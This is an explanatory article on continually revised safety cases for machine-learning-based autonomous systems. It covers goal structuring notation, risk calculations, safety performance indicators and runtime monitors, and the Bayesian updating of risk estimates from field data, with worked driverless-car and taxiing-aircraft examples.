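# Continually revised safety cases for machine-learning-based autonomous systems, and the simulated worlds they rely on

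## What a safety case is, and why a learning system outdates it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The organisation that wants to run a railway, a reactor or a driverless car writes one and gives it to the authority that must approve the operation. In the United Kingdom, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need a safety case before approval (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, *Safety Cases*). *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes a similar arrangement for automated cars, in which the manufacturer submits the case and the type-approval authority decides whether the car may go on public roads.

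Machine learning makes a safety case hard to keep accurate. A driverless car may recognise pedestrians with a neural network whose behaviour comes from training data. The car's makers replace that network from time to time, and the streets change too. The safety case describes the car and the streets as they were understood when it was written, so part of its argument can become false even if nobody edits it.

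### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as that a system can tolerate the failure of any single component. Evidence is a test report, a calculation or an audit record. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough to support the claim.

No claim of safety holds everywhere, so the case must also specify the environment it covers. For a vehicle, this is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions (roads, weather, speeds, places) in which the system is designed and permitted to operate. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road. Its worked example is a traffic-jam pilot for German motorways. The pilot's ODD covers speeds up to 60 km/h, day and night, including in tunnels, but excludes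 rain and construction sites.

Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in goal structuring notation, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines the notation. Rectangles called goals contain claims, and circles called solutions refer to evidence. A parallelogram, called a strategy, describes how lower goals together support a higher one. Solid arrowheads mean "supported by", and hollow ones mean "in the context of". The arrows may never form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

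Kelly and McDermid give a small example in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*. The top rectangle holds the claim that a computer-based control system is safe, and two lines of argument lead down from it. The left one begins with the claim that the engineers have sufficiently addressed every hazard. Context boxes beside this claim refer to the analysis that produced the list of hazards and to the risk levels that define "sufficiently". Three goals sit below it, one for each hazard. The first goal is that one hazard cannot occur, and a circle cites a formal verification, a mathematical proof about the design. The other two goals are that the remaining hazards stay below a numerical limit, and circles cite fault trees, which calculate how component failures combine into a hazard. The right line of argument begins with the claim that the developers built the software with a rigour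 that fits the hazards, and audits of their tools and tests support it.

The weak spot of such a diagram is often an assumption, a statement that the authors deliberately leave unsupported and show as an oval marked "A". Everything beneath the point where it is attached depends on it. One of the standard's examples is that all credible hazards have been identified. If that is false, the top claim lacks support even if every circle in the diagram cites sound work. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group says that using the notation does not establish the truth of an argument.

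### Written before the first day of operation

Authors normally finish a safety case before the system has operated, so the case rests on predicted behaviour. Kelly and McDermid thought this made revision almost inevitable, even if neither the system nor the rules changed. The duty to revise predates the present interest in machine learning, since British railway regulations of 1994 obliged whoever had prepared a case to revise it when appropriate.

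In practice, however, the traditional view has been that the argument establishes enough confidence to approve a system and should not change often, according to *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a 2023 presentation by Denney, Menzies and Pai from NASA's Ames Research Center. On this view, an update after operation begins suggests that the argument was invalid from the start, which gives operators who share the view a reason not to look too hard for flaws in the argument.

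That view is easier to defend when engineers can specify a component completely, check it against the specification and then freeze the design, which they cannot do with learned perception. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a car detect any pedestrian within 50 metres, with a longitudinal error of at most one metre. Intensive testing will always find violations, and no amount of improvement can make it certain that the car will meet the requirement under every new combination of conditions. ISO 26262, the main automotive standard for faults in hardware and software, is based on developers resolving each error they identify. That principle does not suit a learned component, so developers have to claim a failure rate in the safety case instead.

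A failure rate applies to the mix of conditions in which it was measured. If those conditions change, the rate can go out of date even when the neural network is frozen. *Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, a work from Vanderbilt University, attributes the problem to closed-world assumptions made in training, which often fail once the system meets the open world. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, add that developers may also update the models, and conclude that certification based only on a snapshot before deployment is poorly suited to these systems.

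### Four causes of revision

The developer may use new data to change the model's parameters after deployment, which is called continual learning. It takes two forms that are very different to assure. In online learning, the parameters change while the system operates, so after a week on the road two cars of the same type could run different networks, neither of which the engineers tested. With successive retrained releases, the developer trains a new version away from the road, tests it and sends it to the fleet, often over the air. The network then stays fixed until the next release, so the safety case can describe a specific network, though retraining can invalidate evidence gathered on the previous version.

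Environment drift is change in a system's surroundings that makes the safety case's assumptions about them false, even if the system itself stays the same. For example, a city may alter its junctions, or a new kind of scooter may appear. Werling and colleagues point out that automated cars could themselves change how often hazardous situations arise, because other drivers react to them.

Operators may change how they use the system. Kelly and McDermid describe a warning buzzer in British train cabs. The safety argument assumes that drivers heed it. If it sounds more often than it needs to, drivers learn to cancel it by reflex, and the assumption no longer holds, even though the equipment works as designed.

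Practical drift is a slower version of this, in which safeguards gradually loosen during operation and risk rises before any accident reveals it. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) gives the example of an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to taxi. To get more aircraft through a large runway in good weather, the operator might allow wider deviations from the centreline, or let the learned component keep control for longer before disengaging it. Traffic flows better and nothing bad happens, so nobody regards the new practice as a violation.

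A clean record is weak reassurance here. Suppose the approved level is one runway excursion per million taxi operations, but looser practice has raised the true rate to ten per million. The chance of seeing no excursions in 10,000 operations is about 99% at the approved rate and still about 90% at the higher one.

Finally, somebody may discover something that was true all along, such as a component that fails more often than the fault tree predicted or a situation that the hazard analysis missed. The traditional suspicion is fair only in this case, because the argument was invalid from the start. The distinction also matters for old field data, which still describes the system now in service after a discovery and may show how often the overlooked problem occurred. If the model, environment or use has changed instead, some of that data describes conditions that no longer exist.

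### The risk sum

Behind the claim "acceptably safe" there is usually a number, or at least the idea of one:

R = Σₛ P(s) × P(harm | s)

Here s runs over the separate situations that the system can meet in its ODD. P(s) is the probability of meeting situation s in an hour of operation, and P(harm | s) is the probability that the encounter ends in harm of a given severity. R is then the risk of that harm per hour. (For rare events, a probability per hour and a rate per hour are practically the same.)

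Werling and colleagues break the second factor into three probabilities: that the car behaves hazardously in the situation, that a collision follows, and that the collision injures someone. For situations that last, such as following a truck, they multiply the share of driving time by the rate of hazardous behaviour. Op den Camp and de Gelder use the same structure and weight each crash by its consequences.

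A total needs a baseline, and BMW's framework uses human driving. It requires a positive risk balance, meaning that switching the system on must lower risk on average. In an example with made-up statistics, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of manual driving give a combined rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

A second invented example is an automated car that meets only two dangerous situations. Another car cuts in abruptly once every 100 hours, with a 2-in-a-million chance of severe or fatal injury each time, which contributes 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. A pedestrian stands on the carriageway once every 100,000 hours, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of such an injury, which contributes 1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The total is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, a fifth of the human rate. This calculation can go wrong at three points.

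*The assumed situation frequencies may be wrong.* If cut-ins happen ten times as often as assumed, R rises to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ and the car is worse than human drivers, even though its driving ability hasn't changed. This could quite easily happen, because some studies estimate how often situations occur from the traffic history of human-driven vehicles. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems (2021)*, a literature review, reports this practice and notes that automated vehicles may drive differently. For example, other drivers may cut in more often if a car leaves long gaps.

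*Harm probabilities can be wrong* because they often depend on an assumption about how failures combine. In another example from Werling and colleagues, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. From 1,000 recorded encounters, the engineers estimate that the sensors miss a pedestrian about 1, 2 and 3 times in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is only 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Supporting that figure by testing the whole car as a black box would take about 100,000 stops without a failure, so assuming independence cuts the data needed by a factor of 100. But if the two weaker sensors fail in the same fog, so that whenever the better of them misses a pedestrian the other does too, the probability is at least 2 in 1,000, roughly 180 times higher.

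*Missing situations.* Suppose that cargo lies in the lane once in 10,000 hours and causes severe harm in 2 of every 1,000 encounters. That adds 2 × 10⁻⁷, far more than the other two situations together. If nobody listed it, the calculated R leaves it out, and more careful estimates of cut-ins and pedestrians will not reveal the omission. This error is the hardest of the three to guard against. Werling and colleagues know of no method for identifying hazards that can be considered complete, even for a product as limited as a traffic-jam pilot.

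### Where the numbers come from

Few of these numbers can come from driving the finished car alone, because harmful events are too rare. Safety engineers therefore rely on three kinds of world model. A world model is any representation of the environment from which they draw safety conclusions.

Environment assumptions are the situations, event rates and behaviours of others that a hazard or risk analysis takes as given. They supply the list of situations and most values of P(s), which typically come from fleet recordings, accident statistics and expert judgement.

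An engineered simulator combines explicit models of roads, traffic, sensors and vehicle dynamics. Engineers mainly use it to estimate P(harm | s), the probability of harm in scenario s. For example, they run a cut-in thousands of times with different speeds and gaps and count the crashes. Op den Camp and de Gelder hold that such results have value in a safety case only when accompanied by validation of the tools and models.

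A learned world model is a neural network, trained on recordings, that predicts how a scene changes in response to actions. Given camera images and the command to brake, for example, it generates the images that should follow. It can serve the same purpose as an engineered simulator, but it has no separate traffic or tyre model that an engineer could check on its own.

The system also builds a picture of its surroundings while it runs, such as a map of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. Zheng and colleagues call a structured version of this a symbolic world model, which is easy to confuse with the learned world model used in the assessment. In their example of a failure, a pedestrian is missing from the picture, and the planning software may then reason correctly from wrong information. Such an error is a fault in the car, and a good assessment includes it in P(harm | s). An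 error in the environment assumptions, the simulator or the learned world model is a fault in the assessment, and it makes R wrong without changing how the car drives.

### The dynamic safety case

Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) named the continually revised form in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. A dynamic safety case links its claims and assumptions to operational data and is revised when the data contradict them. The four-page paper used an aviation example to set out principles and a lifecycle, and left the formal framework for later. Denney and Pai have since described their paper as the first suggestion to connect safety monitoring to changes in the argument, but Kelly and McDermid had already called for using routine in-service data to find challenges to a case. The link from a particular measurement to a particular claim is more distinctive, and engineers now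 often make it through safety performance indicators.

A decade later, *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), which concerns robots that share a workspace with people, still found few practical applications of dynamic safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives some of the reasons: the volume of operational data is overwhelming, arguments are hard to rebuild automatically when the system's behaviour changes, and there are no unified standards for managing either problem.

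## How a safety argument is connected to measurements in service

Engineers keep a dynamic safety case up to date by repeating four steps, which Habli, in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, calls identify, monitor, analyse and respond. They first look for places where the argument is uncertain and match each one to something they can measure in the system or its environment. They then collect the measurements from vehicle data, maintenance records and incident reports. When a value looks wrong, they work out which claims it weakens. Finally, they change the system, its permitted use or the argument.

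The cycle is slower than the car's own safety functions. Denney and colleagues separate an inner loop, which runs during a mission, from an outer loop, which runs between missions. In the inner loop, a monitor on a taxiing aircraft might detect an unfamiliar camera image and stop the aircraft, which protects that one aircraft on that day. The outer loop, which is the relevant one here, uses the records of many such days to decide whether the safety case still holds.

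### Deriving the monitors from the argument

The cycle depends on choosing the right things to measure. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) propose that engineers go through the finished safety argument element by element and ask what could happen in operation to defeat each one. They complain that engineers often monitor whatever data is available, or rely on judgement alone.

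Engineers write challenge claims, which are statements that would undermine part of the safety argument if they became true. For each one, they name the counter-evidence that would support it. Before deployment, both the challenges and the counter-evidence are hypothetical. Once the system is running, monitors check for the counter-evidence, and if it appears, the engineers may have to treat that part of the argument as defeated. Each monitor therefore needs a quantity to observe, a criterion for judging it and a trigger.

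Hawkins and Ryan Conmy apply this to the object detector of a self-driving vehicle. Some of their results are:

| What the argument relies on | Challenge in service | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its safety requirement | Its performance on the road falls short | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles exceed the test rate by 10% |
| The test cases cover the operating context | The real context differs from the predicted one | Camera images fall outside the test distribution |
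| The test platform represents the real vehicle | Somebody has changed the vehicle | Notice of a modification |
| The developers built the detector soundly | The software has changed since deployment | An unapproved version is running |

Many of the triggers are not statistical. For example, one fires when more than six months have passed since the last camera calibration, which a garage could check from its service records. The information needed to check the triggers is spread among manufacturers, fleet owners, service centres and private owners, possibly in several countries, so someone must be responsible for collecting it.

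The main advantage is that a reviewer can trace each monitor back to the claim it protects and see which claims have no monitor. The method still depends on the engineers thinking of the right challenges.

### A pedestrian detector, from claim to action

The steps are easier to follow with numbers. Those below are invented, apart from the 10% margin.

The *claim* is that the detector meets its safety requirement, which allows at most 30 missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles. In testing it missed 20. Using that result as evidence relies on the *assumption* that the test images resemble the streets where the fleet drives. The *metric* is misses per 1,000 miles across the fleet, and the *threshold* is 22, which is 10% above the test result. The threshold is stricter than the requirement so that a breach gives a warning while the claim may still be true.

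Over 100,000 miles the fleet records 2,600 misses, or 26 per 1,000 miles, and the trigger fires. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest checking whether the streets differ from those in the tests, whether a subsystem is performing worse than expected, whether the problem affects only part of the fleet, and whether the engineers set the trigger badly.

Suppose they divide the data by place and time. Across 80,000 miles the rate is still 20, but across the 20,000 miles driven at dusk in one city it is 50. The detector is far outside the requirement in those conditions, but the fleet average of 26 is within it, so an operator who looked only at the average could decide to do nothing. If the monitor on camera images has also fired at dusk in that city, the assumption about the test images is probably the one that is wrong.

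The engineers must now either rebut the counter-evidence or act on it. They might argue that the lidar, a laser sensor, detected the pedestrians whom the camera missed, so the vehicle as a whole remained safe. An argument that the conditions are unlikely to recur would be weak, because dusk comes every day. Without a good rebuttal, the operator could stop driving in that city at dusk, lower its vehicles' speed limit there or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet. The engineers then state the restriction at the top of the safety case and keep monitoring until they have fixed the problem, perhaps by retraining the detector.

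Denney and colleagues propose choosing the response by comparing the revised accident risk with the target. If the safeguards have weakened but the risk is still below the target, the operator can improve them or accept the extra risk. If the risk exceeds the target, operation should stop. They also consider a case in which accidents become more frequent even though the known causes and safeguards all behave as predicted. The design is then incomplete, because the analysis has left something out.

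### Safety performance indicators and UL 4600

The car industry usually calls such a measurement a safety performance indicator (SPI). An SPI is a metric with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case, and a breach of the threshold shows that the claim may be false. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, makes SPIs mandatory. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard's main requirements for them. Developers must build SPIs into the safety case, collect the breaches and use them to improve the product. They must also record which version of the system each piece of SPI data came from, and consider whether a software update calls for different SPIs.

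UL 4600 also distinguishes lagging indicators from leading ones. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) gives crashes, near hits and traffic violations as examples of lagging indicators, which measure the remaining risk directly. Leading indicators, such as sensor malfunctions and perception failures, are supposed to reveal trouble before anyone is hurt. The standard does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone, and it highly recommends comparing predictions based on leading indicators with later lagging results and recalibrating accordingly.

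Ordinary evidence supports a claim and mostly exists before the assessment, whereas an SPI is meant to detect signs that the claim is false. Wagner and Carlan want every SPI to be within its threshold when operation begins, but admit that confidence in this is initially low because there is so little data.

An SPI within its threshold never proves the claim, since the claim can fail in ways that the SPI does not capture. It is safer to take a breach to mean only that the claim may be false, unless the threshold and the claim use exactly the same limit. Ratiu and colleagues treat a breach as a violation of the claim itself, but in the pedestrian example a rate of 23 breaches the threshold and still meets the requirement.

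Ratiu and colleagues then apply the same scrutiny to the argument for using SPIs to protect a safety case, which the standard leaves largely implicit. Their pattern for this argument begins with the claim that the organisation's SPIs keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. This requires engineers to define a sufficient set of SPIs, collect and analyse breaches in time, and respond adequately.

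The paper lists 11 challenges to this argument. For example, every set of SPIs might be insufficient in an open environment, or a leading indicator may fire too late for anyone to act. To detect such failures, Ratiu and colleagues propose eight "meta-SPIs", which monitor how well the SPIs are working. One fires if a loss occurs without any earlier breach lower in the argument. Another fires if the same SPI is breached again before the engineers have finished analysing the previous breach, a sign that the safety team is overloaded. A third fires if breaches continue after the response that should have ended them.

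These checks look easy to run, since most need little more than a dated log of breaches, analyses and responses. But the check for unpredicted losses works only after a loss has occurred. Ratiu and colleagues describe their set as a starting point and have not yet validated it.

### Keeping the indicators and the argument consistent

Engineers may edit a safety argument and forget the measurements tied to it, or change a threshold without checking the related claim. Denney and Pai try to prevent this with a *safety measurement basis*, the connected set of everything the organisation measures for the safety case. It starts with *measures*, such as an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline. *Metrics* are calculated from these measures. An *indicator* adds a threshold and an exposure, the amount of operation over which the threshold applies, as in "at most one runway excursion in a million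 taxi operations". The basis also links each indicator to the claims, assumptions, safeguards and evidence it concerns.

Denney and Pai then define what it means for the basis and the argument to be consistent. They use two operations. F takes an argument and extracts its indicators. G takes a set of indicators and builds a skeleton argument around them. The skeleton starts from an accident and works backwards: the risk is acceptable if the safeguards work and the causes are as rare as stated. Consistency requires

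F;G ≤ I and G;F = I

where the semicolon means "followed by", I means "no change", and ≤ allows the original argument to be more detailed than the result. Under the first condition, if engineers extract the indicators from an argument and build a skeleton from them, the original argument must contain all the reasoning in that skeleton. It may contain more. Under the second, if they build a skeleton from a set of indicators and extract the indicators again, they must get the same set back.

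Suppose the argument for the taxiing aircraft relies on emergency braking working 99% of the time. A consistent basis has an indicator for braking failures, so deleting that indicator creates a detectable mismatch. The definition is still only an outline, and it excludes changes such as replacing one safeguard with another. It also compares the argument only with the indicators, so the two are consistent even if both contain the same mistaken 99%. Correcting such a figure requires field data. Denney and Pai's calculation for the taxiing aircraft belongs with the methods for revising risk estimates.

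### Automating the updates: a nuclear inspection robot

Keeping all these links up to date by hand is laborious, so researchers have tried to generate parts of the argument automatically. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that covers design, operation and later changes. Its example is a wheeled robot that visits four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. The robot slows down if the radiation passes one threshold, and stops and waits for retrieval if it passes a higher one.

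Two kinds of formal verification check the design. The tool RoboChart, used with a model checker, tests the control logic, for example whether the right speed command follows every radiation reading. PRISM, another model checker, calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot completes its route without entering a forbidden zone.

Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote software that updates the safety argument from PRISM results. When an engineer saves a file of properties to check, the software runs PRISM, reads the results and regenerates a diagram in goal structuring notation, with one goal for each property. This removes much of the copying and the risk that the argument cites outdated results.

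Much of the rest is manual or does not exist yet. Engineers link the RoboChart results and label the generated diagram by hand. The labels show which goals depend on evidence from operation and the resources needed to replace that evidence. The operational monitors and the tools for handling later changes are future work. In the plan, a goal would reopen if confidence in it fell below a set level, such as 0.95. Learned components are also left for later, so the example does not yet test the framework on the systems that most need continual revision.

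The lack of a link to measurements in service matters because PRISM works from assumed probabilities, including the chance that the robot strays into a forbidden zone. If the real robot strays twice as often as assumed, the software can still use the old number to regenerate an argument that looks up to date.

### What the monitors can miss

*Some assumptions cannot be measured directly.* For example, no sensor can show whether engineers have identified all credible hazards. An operator can look for symptoms of a missed hazard, such as an incident that fits none of the listed ones, but by then the hazard has already appeared on the road. *A vision for the dynamic safety assurance of ML-enabled autonomous driving systems* (Belle, Hemmati and Lethbridge, 2023) argues that developers can neither model nor measure such unknown unknowns with existing methods. It suggests using machine learning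 during operation to predict unusual situations before they cause harm. It is a position paper without experiments. The predictor would also need its own safety argument.

*The correct answer is often unknown in service.* Misses are easy to count in a test, where people have labelled every pedestrian, but on the road nothing records that the camera failed to detect one. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy say that every monitor needs a mechanism for obtaining its data, but do not specify one for missed pedestrians. An operator might count a miss whenever the lidar detects a pedestrian and the camera does not. Suppose the camera misses 20 pedestrians per 1,000 miles and the lidar detects 90% of them, which gives a count of 18. In fog the camera misses 30, but the lidar detects only 60% of those, so the count is again 18, even though the real number of misses has risen by half. The uncounted pedestrians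 are the ones both sensors missed, and they are in the most danger. Having people label a random sample of recordings would help, but it costs money and takes time.

Indicators that count accidents can be late, because accidents are too rare to reveal a rise in risk quickly. Leading indicators produce data faster, but someone must show that they predict accidents. That requires data on accidents or at least near misses, which are rare in a good system.

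*False alarms* are more common when a threshold is sensitive. If the detector that misses 20 pedestrians per 1,000 miles has a trigger at anything above 22, and misses occur independently at a steady rate, chance alone will fire the trigger in about 28% of 1,000-mile periods. Engineers who investigate that many false alarms will soon stop taking them seriously. Over 100,000 miles, the same 10% margin gives a false alarm less than once in 100,000 periods. But a fleet that drives 10,000 miles a day needs ten days to cover that distance, and in the example above the detector would by then have missed 600 more pedestrians at dusk than the tests predicted. Engineers therefore need to choose the exposure that Denney and Pai include in an indicator as carefully as the threshold.

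Safety cases are expensive to maintain. One change can make many others necessary, which Kelly and McDermid call a "ripple effect". Jaradat and Bate warn in *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk* that seemingly minor changes can have a major impact because the parts of a safety case depend heavily on one another. For *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima reviewed research published from 2000 to 2020 and found 65 papers describing 26 approaches to automating maintenance. They report that industry still maintained safety cases by hand, with frequent errors and at considerable expense.

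The tools they reviewed would have reduced that labour only partly. Of the 26 tools, 17 could flag parts of the argument that a change had not affected, leaving engineers to check them. Only two assessed the impact of a change quantitatively. The comparison credited none with specifically handling a change in the operating environment, even though UL 4600 requires maintenance when the intended environment changes. This is a serious gap for driverless cars. Newer tools have appeared since 2020, but *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) still describes manual maintenance as slow, resource-intensive and prone to inconsistency.

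### Can a monitored case still confirm itself?

A sceptic could still call the result paperwork, because the people who want to show that the system is safe write the argument, choose the indicators and set the thresholds. They can easily pick indicators that will stay within limits, and a display that shows no breaches then looks like proof of safety. Chen and colleagues note that engineers sometimes draw the argument afterwards, to document decisions they have already made. Monitoring such an argument does not make it less biased.

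The usual reply is to search deliberately for reasons why the system might be unsafe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) makes this search part of writing the case and suggests that better process will help more than new notations or tools. The search should begin early enough to influence the design and continue during operation. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 framework calls the doubts found this way *defeaters*, explicit counterarguments that the developer must either answer or openly accept as remaining risk. The challenge claims of Hawkins and Ryan Conmy work in the same way, but monitors also keep looking for evidence that the claims are true.

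This is an improvement because the developer's work is not finished until they have listed ways in which the detector could fail, which is harder than only collecting successful tests. But the developer usually chooses what goes on the list, and can fill it with objections that are easy to answer. Chen and colleagues, who favour Assurance 2.0, concede that confirmation bias and handling defeaters in practice remain problems. There is also little evidence yet that the approach catches more errors in service. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrated their method with simplified examples, and left it to later work to test the method with independent engineers and observe how well the monitors perform.

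Written defeaters do give outsiders something to inspect. If the operator in the pedestrian example had decided that the misses at dusk were harmless because the lidar detected the pedestrians, the safety case would include that rebuttal, and a regulator could ask to see the lidar data.

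## How field data revise the risk estimate

A breached indicator is a sign that a claim may be false, but it doesn't show how much the risk has changed. To update the estimate, engineers add the field data to the original calculation. They usually do this by Bayesian updating, which starts from a probability based on earlier evidence and adjusts it as observations arrive. The method works well for safeguards that operate often but is much weaker for rare harms such as deaths.

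### The beta-binomial update

Suppose a safeguard works with a fixed but unknown probability p each time it is needed. Engineers can describe their beliefs about p with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose height is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Its mean is a/(a + b), where a and b act like counts of past successes and failures.

The safeguard then operates n times and succeeds y times. If the trials are independent, the probability of this result is proportional to pʸ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʸ, which is the binomial formula. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two expressions, so the exponents add:

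Beta(a, b) → Beta(a + y, b + n − y)

The engineers add the new successes and failures to the old ones. The more earlier evidence they have, the less ten new observations will change the mean.

### The taxiing aircraft

Denney and Pai apply this to their taxiing aircraft, which is moving at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, with centreline markings that may be obscured. One safeguard, called perception failover, should disengage the neural network when its position estimates become unreliable. If the aircraft still strays from the centreline, emergency braking should stop it before it runs off the side of the runway.

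In 32 flight tests, the failover worked 24 times and failed 8 times. These results give a Beta(24, 8) distribution for its reliability, with a mean of 0.75. Once the aircraft is in service, the operator lets the network keep control for longer. Over the next 10 operations in these conditions, the failover fails 4 times by the original standard. Denney and Pai keep that standard because a count based on the looser standard would hide the drift. The distribution becomes Beta(30, 12), and the mean falls to 0.714.

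They also treat the four failures as evidence about the runway, since obscured markings must have triggered the failover each time. Their estimate of how often markings are obscured rises from 5% to 6.7% of operations. With both new means in the risk model, the estimated probability of a runway overrun in these conditions rises from 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.39 × 10⁻⁵ per operation. The *risk ratio*, the new probability divided by the approved one, is 1.49. The risk category stays the same because each category covers a wide range of probabilities. An operator who checked only the category would therefore miss an increase of almost half.

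The operator then also relaxes the second safeguard, allowing wider deviations from the centreline before emergency braking starts. The braking's reliability is now about 0.96, and the overrun probability rises to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, 15 times the approved level. This exceeds the safety target even if no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai suggest plotting the risk ratio over time, since a steady upward slope would be a sign of practical drift.

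The numbers are illustrative and slightly inconsistent. The failover calculation is based on ten occasions when the safeguard was needed, but the calculation for obscured markings is based on only four. If there were four and the failover failed every time, the risk from obscured markings would rise by a factor of about 1.8, or about 2.2 if there were ten. Either way, the increase would be larger than the example suggests.

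The weight of the old tests is also a problem, because the update assumes that p is fixed and the operator has just changed it. The 32 tests measured the stricter safeguard, and they outweigh the ten operations with the looser one, whose success rate in service was only 0.6. Engineers should probably give old evidence less weight after a known change, but the formula does not determine how much less.

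Finally, Denney and Pai's prototype passes only mean values through the risk model. Under Beta(30, 12), the 95% range for the failover's reliability is roughly 0.57 to 0.84, so it might fail in anywhere from 16% to 43% of cases. A safeguard that still had its original reliability of 0.75 would have about a 22% chance of failing at least four times in ten attempts. The risk ratio of 1.49 could therefore be partly chance, which a reader can't tell from the ratio alone. Denney and Pai plan to carry the full uncertainty through the model.

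### Separate estimates for separate situations

A single failure rate averages over easy and hard conditions, so it can hide a serious weakness in a learned component. The fleet average, for example, hid the pedestrian detector's weakness at dusk.

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore keeps one estimate per situation. Engineers choose a few context dimensions, such as rain, wind and time of day, and each combination of values is a situation. Three dimensions with two values each give eight situations. The method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation. The observations could come from shadow mode, in which a model runs on live data without affecting the vehicle.

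CUBICS expresses each estimate as an opinion in subjective logic, a way of calculating with probabilities that keeps lack of evidence visible. For r successes and s failures, the opinion has three parts that add up to 1:

belief = r/(r + s + 2)
disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

The expected probability of success is the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. The base rate is the probability that engineers would assume without any data. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability equals the mean of Beta(r + 1, s + 1), so this is the beta-binomial update in another notation.

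A vehicle's situation may be uncertain. If a failure occurs when the estimated probability is 80% for clear weather and 20% for fog, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the clear-weather count and 0.2 to the fog count. The combined estimate then weights each situation by its estimated frequency, as in the risk sum.

The fractional update ignores what a failure suggests about the situation. Suppose a detector fails in 1% of cases in clear weather and 50% in fog, and the vehicle always assigns an 80% probability to clear weather and 20% to fog. Both estimates will then settle at the average, 10.8%, however much data arrives. The method can separate the two conditions only if the vehicle can at least partly tell them apart.

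Herd and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment that simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates started from almost complete uncertainty and converged on the true rates, though the distributions stayed wider for rare situations. The simulation supplied the true situation in every cycle, so each observation counted fully towards one situation, and the experiment did not test how the estimates behave when the situation is uncertain. It shows only that the calculation works when its assumptions hold.

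The other experiment used BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled driving images. Herd and colleagues trained an object detector called YOLOv12 and measured its recall, the share of labelled people that it found, on the 10,000 validation images. Some of the results were:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
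| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled estimate is close to the one for clear days and does not show the poor result in fog. The combined CUBICS estimate is also 0.653, but its uncertainty is 21 times higher because it accounts for how little evidence there is from rare situations and for doubt about how often they occur.

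For fog, Herd and colleagues suggest restricting deployment or collecting more data. The existing data seem to justify the restriction. If the 22 people were independent trials, a detector with a true recall of 65% would find five or fewer of them less than once in 10,000 times. But several people may have appeared in the same image, which would weaken the evidence.

The base rate that the engineers assume hardly matters where data are plentiful. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 changed estimated recall on clear days by less than 0.001. In fog at dawn or dusk, the same change had a noticeable effect, raising estimated recall from 0.217 to 0.283.

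Wrong weather labels are more dangerous. Herd and colleagues assigned up to half of the clear-day records to harder situations and found that the estimates for those situations became too optimistic. They conclude that such errors mostly blur the differences between situations and do not create false precision. But their own formulas suggest that false precision can occur in rare conditions. If 1% of the clear-day records are mislabeled as fog, the estimated recall in fog becomes less accurate, rising from 0.25 to 0.51, while its stated uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030.

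The number of situations also limits CUBICS in practice. Ten dimensions with two values each produce 1,024 combinations, many of which will contain almost no data. CUBICS also gives old observations the same weight as new ones, and it counts a missed pedestrian beside the car the same as one far away.

### When no harm has occurred

Detection failures are common enough to count, but deaths are not. If the true probability of a death per mile is p, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

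n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Supporting a failure rate below p at 95% confidence takes about 3/p trials without a failure. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use the 2013 death rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with the same confidence that autonomous vehicles match this rate, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Strigini (2021) points out that 100 vehicles driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

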